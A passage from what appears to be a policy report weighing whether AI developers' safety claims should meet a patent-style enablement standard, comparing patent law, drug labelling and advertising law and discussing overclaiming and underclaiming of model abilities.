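The FTC's rule also fits overclaims better than California's, because the FTC does not have to prove that an unsupported claim is false. But the rule concerns claims likely to influence customers, so an advertisement that quotes a "very low" risk rating would be an ordinary target, while a long risk report for researchers and policymakers would be a less obvious one.

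### Patent office, private reviewer and regulator

The two regulators in this table have such different powers that they need separate columns.

| | USPTO | METR, as a private reviewer | California Attorney General | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The examiner must give reasons for doubt, then the applicant must supply evidence | No fixed rule; METR publishes its own judgement | The state must prove a violation | The developer must justify its risk assessment; the Commission must establish a violation before it imposes a fine |
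| Access | The application, published knowledge and whatever the applicant submits | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Published documents and whatever an investigation obtains | Model reports, answers to formal requests and the model itself |
| Power to refuse | Can refuse the claim before it has any legal force | None | Cannot block a release under SB 53 | No approval before release, but can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
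| Appeal | Patent Trial and Appeal Board, then the Federal Circuit | None; the developer can comment on drafts or reply in public | State courts | Court of Justice of the European Union |
| Penalty | Loss of the claim | Public criticism | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

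## Should AI safety claims be held to the patent standard?

Under a patent standard for AI, a developer could claim safety only as far as its published case, on the day it made the claim, gave an expert good reason to believe it. The argument for adopting that standard has five premises:

1. Overbroad safety claims shift the risk of error onto the people who rely on them.
2. Developers can state the scope of a claim precisely enough for others to check it.
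3. An outsider can judge whether the evidence covers that scope.
4. Narrowing a claim improves what the developer deploys.
5. The patent standard strikes roughly the right balance between too much caution and too little.

### Who pays when a claim is too broad

If a hospital buys a chatbot for its children's ward because the developer has called it safe for everyone, the developer keeps the fee even if the claim is false and the chatbot endangers the children. A well-supported claim can also be false, but the hospital can at least use the evidence to judge the risk before buying. When the developer claims more than the evidence supports, the hospital can't tell how large the risk is.

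Courts can shift some of the risk back to the developer by making it pay compensation. Compensation works better for a wrong dose than for a catastrophe. A company worth £10 billion that causes £1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, and the victims may include people who never used its product.

Overbroad patents also harm other people. When the Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Amgen* in 2021, Judge Lourie wrote that claiming a broad class without inventing its members "discourages invention by others". An overbroad AI safety claim can lead to a patient's death, which is worse than a rival researcher's lost opportunity, so the reason for limiting claims is at least as strong for AI as for patents.

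### Whether developers can state the scope precisely

A developer can easily specify the model version, language and tools it tested, but it is harder to specify the method the testers used to get the model to do its best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration unless it includes this information. It cites METR's finding that, on some tasks for AI agents, changing the method made much more difference than changing the model version.

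Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a test score is evidence of an ability only if the tester has a theory of what having that ability means. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording. Across five wordings of each question, it gets 90 right at least once and 40 right every time. Its score could be 40%, 70% or 90%, depending on what the tester means by "can answer". Chemists can define a class of compounds by drawing its structure, but AI researchers have no equivalent for abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the field lacks even a widely accepted way of classifying abilities.

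In *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014), the Supreme Court held that patent claims need not be perfectly precise, but skilled readers must be able to determine their scope with "reasonable certainty". A developer could test its own wording against a similar standard by writing short descriptions of 50 possible uses and asking two outside experts to sort them, separately, into those the claim covers and those it does not. If the experts disagree about 20 of them, the claim needs rewriting. Jo and Wilson also propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would record and justify their assumptions. With such methods, developers could make most claims precise enough to check, though they would first have to define terms such as "severe harm".

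### Whether an outsider can judge the evidence

Outsiders can often show that a safety claim is too broad, since a single gap in testing, such as an untested language, means that "safe for everyone" lacks support. It is much harder to confirm that the evidence is sufficient. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system's performance depends so heavily on the chosen examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that it cannot perform a dangerous task.

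Some of the best evidence may also be missing from the document. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone judging how probable something is should use everything they know, a principle called the requirement of total evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never worsens their expected result by looking at free evidence before choosing.

Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and will approve it at 90% confidence. The published test results are four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, which raises the regulator's confidence to 80%. The team's long record with similar systems is independent evidence, and it is five times as likely if the model is safe. Together they give odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. The regulator would therefore approve the model on all the evidence but not on the published tests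 alone.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. For instance, a team that has to write a persuasive case may stop investigating once it has enough evidence for one. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests.

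The best reply to the total-evidence objection is that making a decision and publishing a claim require different rules. Good's proof applies to people who can examine the evidence themselves, but readers of a safety report see only what the developer selected. If a developer consults ten experts and mentions only the three who were confident, those three opinions are worth very little to the reader.

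The developer can still put much expert judgement into the document by reporting whom it asked, the exact question, every answer, and how accurate the experts' earlier predictions were. An engineer's unexplained unease is harder to document. A sensible rule would let undocumented evidence stop a release but not widen a published claim. This would sometimes delay a safe model because of a mistaken hunch, but it would prevent developers from supporting a public claim with evidence that nobody else can examine.

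### Whether narrower wording makes a deployment safer

When an inventor narrows a patent claim, rivals can use whatever it no longer covers. Narrowing a safety claim has no such automatic effect, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed. Testing has the same limitation, since a developer may get accurate results and then let other priorities override them (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

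A narrower claim can still improve a deployment if other people's decisions depend on it. A hospital that reads "tested only on adults asking in English" has a reason to keep the chatbot out of its children's ward, and an insurer can refuse to cover its use there. Neither can protect people when the developer runs the model internally, because there is no buyer.

The argument requires a rule that developers may not deploy a model outside the scope of its safety claim. A developer that wanted to keep serving children would then have to gather evidence about them. The rule would also have to cover foreseeable uses. Otherwise, a company could exclude children in its terms of service while knowing that thousands of them use the product. Patent law has no such rule, so the fourth premise fails unless regulators or customers supply one.

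### Where the patent standard is too lenient

A patent can survive even if some members of the claimed class do not work, but a single failure may defeat a claim to prevent catastrophe. Suppose people use a product a million times and it fails once in every 10,000 uses, or 100 times in all. If each failure wastes £5 of glue, the total loss is £500. If each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths.

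A defender of the patent standard can answer that developers don't have to promise zero failures. If a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year, its evidence must support that number. But we can't use patent law to decide whether one in ten million is low enough, because the enablement requirement doesn't depend on how much harm a failure would do.

### The debate over genus claims

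Some patent scholars think the standard is too strict. *The Death of the Genus Claim* (Karshtedt, Lemley and Seymore, 2020) argues that over about thirty years the Federal Circuit made it nearly impossible to defend a claim to a class of chemicals. It cites dozens of decisions, including two in which the court threw out multi-billion-dollar jury verdicts. It finds only a few claims that have survived since 1990 and explains each by some special circumstance. In one case the class seemed to have only about 22 members, and in another it was already well known. Other cases were contests over which of two inventors came first, where neither side had reason to argue that the claim was too broad.

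Karshtedt and colleagues think the court has changed what a patent must teach. A patent once had to let a chemist make and use members of the class without too much trouble, but now it must, in effect, identify which members work, which is impossible for a class of millions. They consider this unnecessary. Even if 40% of the explosive mixtures in *Atlas Powder* failed, a chemist would probably need only two or three tries to find one that worked.

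One illustration comes from an artist who makes pictures by arranging 16 tiles in a four-by-four grid. If each tile can face four ways, there are 16! × 4¹⁶ arrangements, or about 90 sextillion, but nobody has to try them all to use the method.

Karshtedt and colleagues also accuse the court of inconsistency. When deciding whether a compound is too obvious to patent, the court often presumes that a chemist could predict how a close relative of a known compound will behave, but it tends to assume the opposite when judging whether a patent teaches enough.

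They would still reject some broad claims, such as Sawyer and Man's claim to fibrous lamp filaments, because the materials had nothing relevant in common. They write that the inventors might as well have claimed "filaments beginning with the letter P". They also accept that claims to antibodies defined only by function, like Amgen's, may fail even the older, more lenient test.

Judge Lourie answered them in the 2021 *Amgen* opinion, writing that claims to a class are "alive and well" when properly supported. Amgen's claims lacked that support because its guidance did not cover the outlying parts of the class. The company still had a separate patent on the antibody it had actually invented. Holman (2022), in *Is the Chemical Genus Claim Really "Dead" at the Federal Circuit?*, reanalysed the decisions that Karshtedt and colleagues had relied on and concluded that they did not show a marked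 shift in the law. In a second article, Holman reviewed many decisions on chemical classes and again found little evidence of a pronounced change.

Patent protection for antibodies did become narrower. *Don't Be Too Alarmed by the New SCOTUS Antibody Ruling* (Bonis, 2023) describes a study which found that 70% of approved antibody patents defined the antibody by its target in the early 2000s, and almost none did by 2011. These figures show that inventors stopped getting such broad patents, but they don't show that the inventors had deserved them. Mark Lemley and Jake Sherkow argue in *The Antibody Patent Paradox* (2023) that the requirement to teach the "full scope" of a claim is a particular problem for antibodies.

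*Teva* is a recent exception. The Federal Circuit relied partly on *In re Herschler* (1979), in which an inventor discovered that a chemical called DMSO helps steroids pass through the skin. One example of a steroid was enough because a skilled reader would understand that the others would work too. In *Teva Ruling Offers Patentees New Support For Genus Claims*, Biegler, Rearick and Knauss (2026) doubt that *Teva* will help many other patent owners, because Eli Lilly had effectively conceded crucial facts in an earlier dispute. They also see a possible conflict with *Amgen*, because the Federal Circuit did not explain how a reader could find all the antibodies without screening.

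A long run of defeats in court does not prove that the standard is unfair, since companies may mostly challenge the weakest claims. Karshtedt and colleagues acknowledge that the drug industry has prospered. Its revenues rose by more than 800% between 1992 and 2017, and companies kept obtaining patents and suing over them. Karshtedt and colleagues suggest that many lawyers may not have noticed the change, or that patent doctrine matters less to innovation than people think. The industry might have done better with stronger patents, but these figures give no sign that it suffered.

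The argument for leniency depends on testing being easy. A chemist can test a compound before relying on it and loses only an afternoon if it fails, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a dose usually cannot test the answer before taking the medicine. People who use AI therefore need to know which uses are unsafe, even if chemists do not need a list of failed compounds. The warning about impossible demands still applies to AI, because no developer can test every prompt.

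### What too much caution would cost in AI

Suppose a medical chatbot would prevent 50 deaths a year in places with no doctors. There is a chance q that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it would cause 500 deaths instead. Another year of testing would certainly reveal the flaw. Waiting saves more lives than it costs only if

500q > 50(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 9%. If the flaw would kill 500,000 people, waiting is better whenever q is above about 1 in 10,000. Any fixed level of proof would therefore be too strict for the first chatbot or too lenient for the second.

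An overly strict standard could also make developers say less. If a company risks a penalty for each poorly supported claim but can release a model without making any, its lawyers will advise it to publish as little as possible. The public would get fewer false assurances, but also less information about the tests. A strict standard therefore works only if developers are also required to make safety claims.

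### The danger of claiming too little

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers were describing language models as less capable than they were. A well-known 2017 paper had shown that misleading additions to a text could fool the reading-comprehension systems of the time. Researchers continued to cite it as evidence about current systems, although by 2019 newer models had roughly halved the error rate on its tests.

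Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on language model behaviour from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. The typical paper came out nearly three years after the model it studied. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, models' time horizons would double ten times in three years, increasing by a factor of about 1,000.

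A test's design can also make a model look weaker than it is. Some researchers build test sets entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero on them however capable it is, and similar models will probably do badly too.

Bowman feared that understating what AI systems can do would damage researchers' credibility. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe critics who call it useless, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for what better systems will do.

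Understating a model's dangerous abilities overstates its safety. Suppose a developer reports that its model "failed 90% of attempts to find a serious software flaw". The statement is narrow, accurate and fully supported, but it describes only single attempts. If attempts are independent, a user who makes 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success, so readers who take the statement as reassurance will be badly wrong.

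Narrowing the sentence further would not help. The developer would have to report how success changes with more attempts, better tools and more skilled users, or say that it has not tested this. It should also give its best estimate of what the model could do under those conditions, clearly labelled as such.

Patent law hardly needs a rule against claiming too little, because inventors who do so lose protection they could have had. But an AI developer may benefit from understating a dangerous ability, since a higher rating could require it to add costly safeguards or delay a release.

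### Drug labels

Drug regulation ties a product's approved uses to evidence about particular patients and conditions. In the United States, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a stated use, the company must show by adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works for that use. The label states which patients and doses the approval covers. If the company has not established that the drug is safe and effective for children, it must say so on the label. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing as well as what the company has shown.

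The FDA does not always require a full set of new trials for each group. It can accept evidence that a drug works in adults to support its use in children if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both, usually with additional data on how children's bodies process the drug. This resembles the patent rule that a shared "general quality" can support a claim to a whole class. Drug regulation also has safeguards that patent law lacks. Regulators weigh benefits against harms, so they can accept a dangerous side effect in a cancer drug that they would reject in a headache pill. After approval, the company must report serious unexpected side effects and update its warnings.

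However, labels do not fully control use. US doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA has not approved. In 2006, David Radley and colleagues estimated that such prescriptions made up 21% of the use of common drugs in 2001, and that 73% of those prescriptions had little or no scientific support. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can block some uses outside the label, but it loses that control once it lets people download the model.

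### Advertising law

US advertising law requires a company to have evidence before it makes a claim, as in the Workado case, and health claims can require a lot of evidence. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC require at least one randomised trial in people before a juice company could claim that its products treat or prevent disease, but did not let it require two trials for every such claim.

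Advertising law also covers what ordinary people would reasonably understand from an advertisement, including what it only implies. Patent examiners read a claim as a skilled person in the field would, but many people who rely on AI safety claims are not experts. If a company announces a "safe" chatbot in a headline and mentions on page 140 of its system card that it tested the chatbot only with adults, a patent examiner might accept the two together. The FTC could still find the headline misleading, because most customers won't read that far.

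Advertising law provides no method for deciding how far test results support a claim about untested cases. It also leaves a company largely free to sell a product it has hardly tested, as long as the company makes no safety claim.
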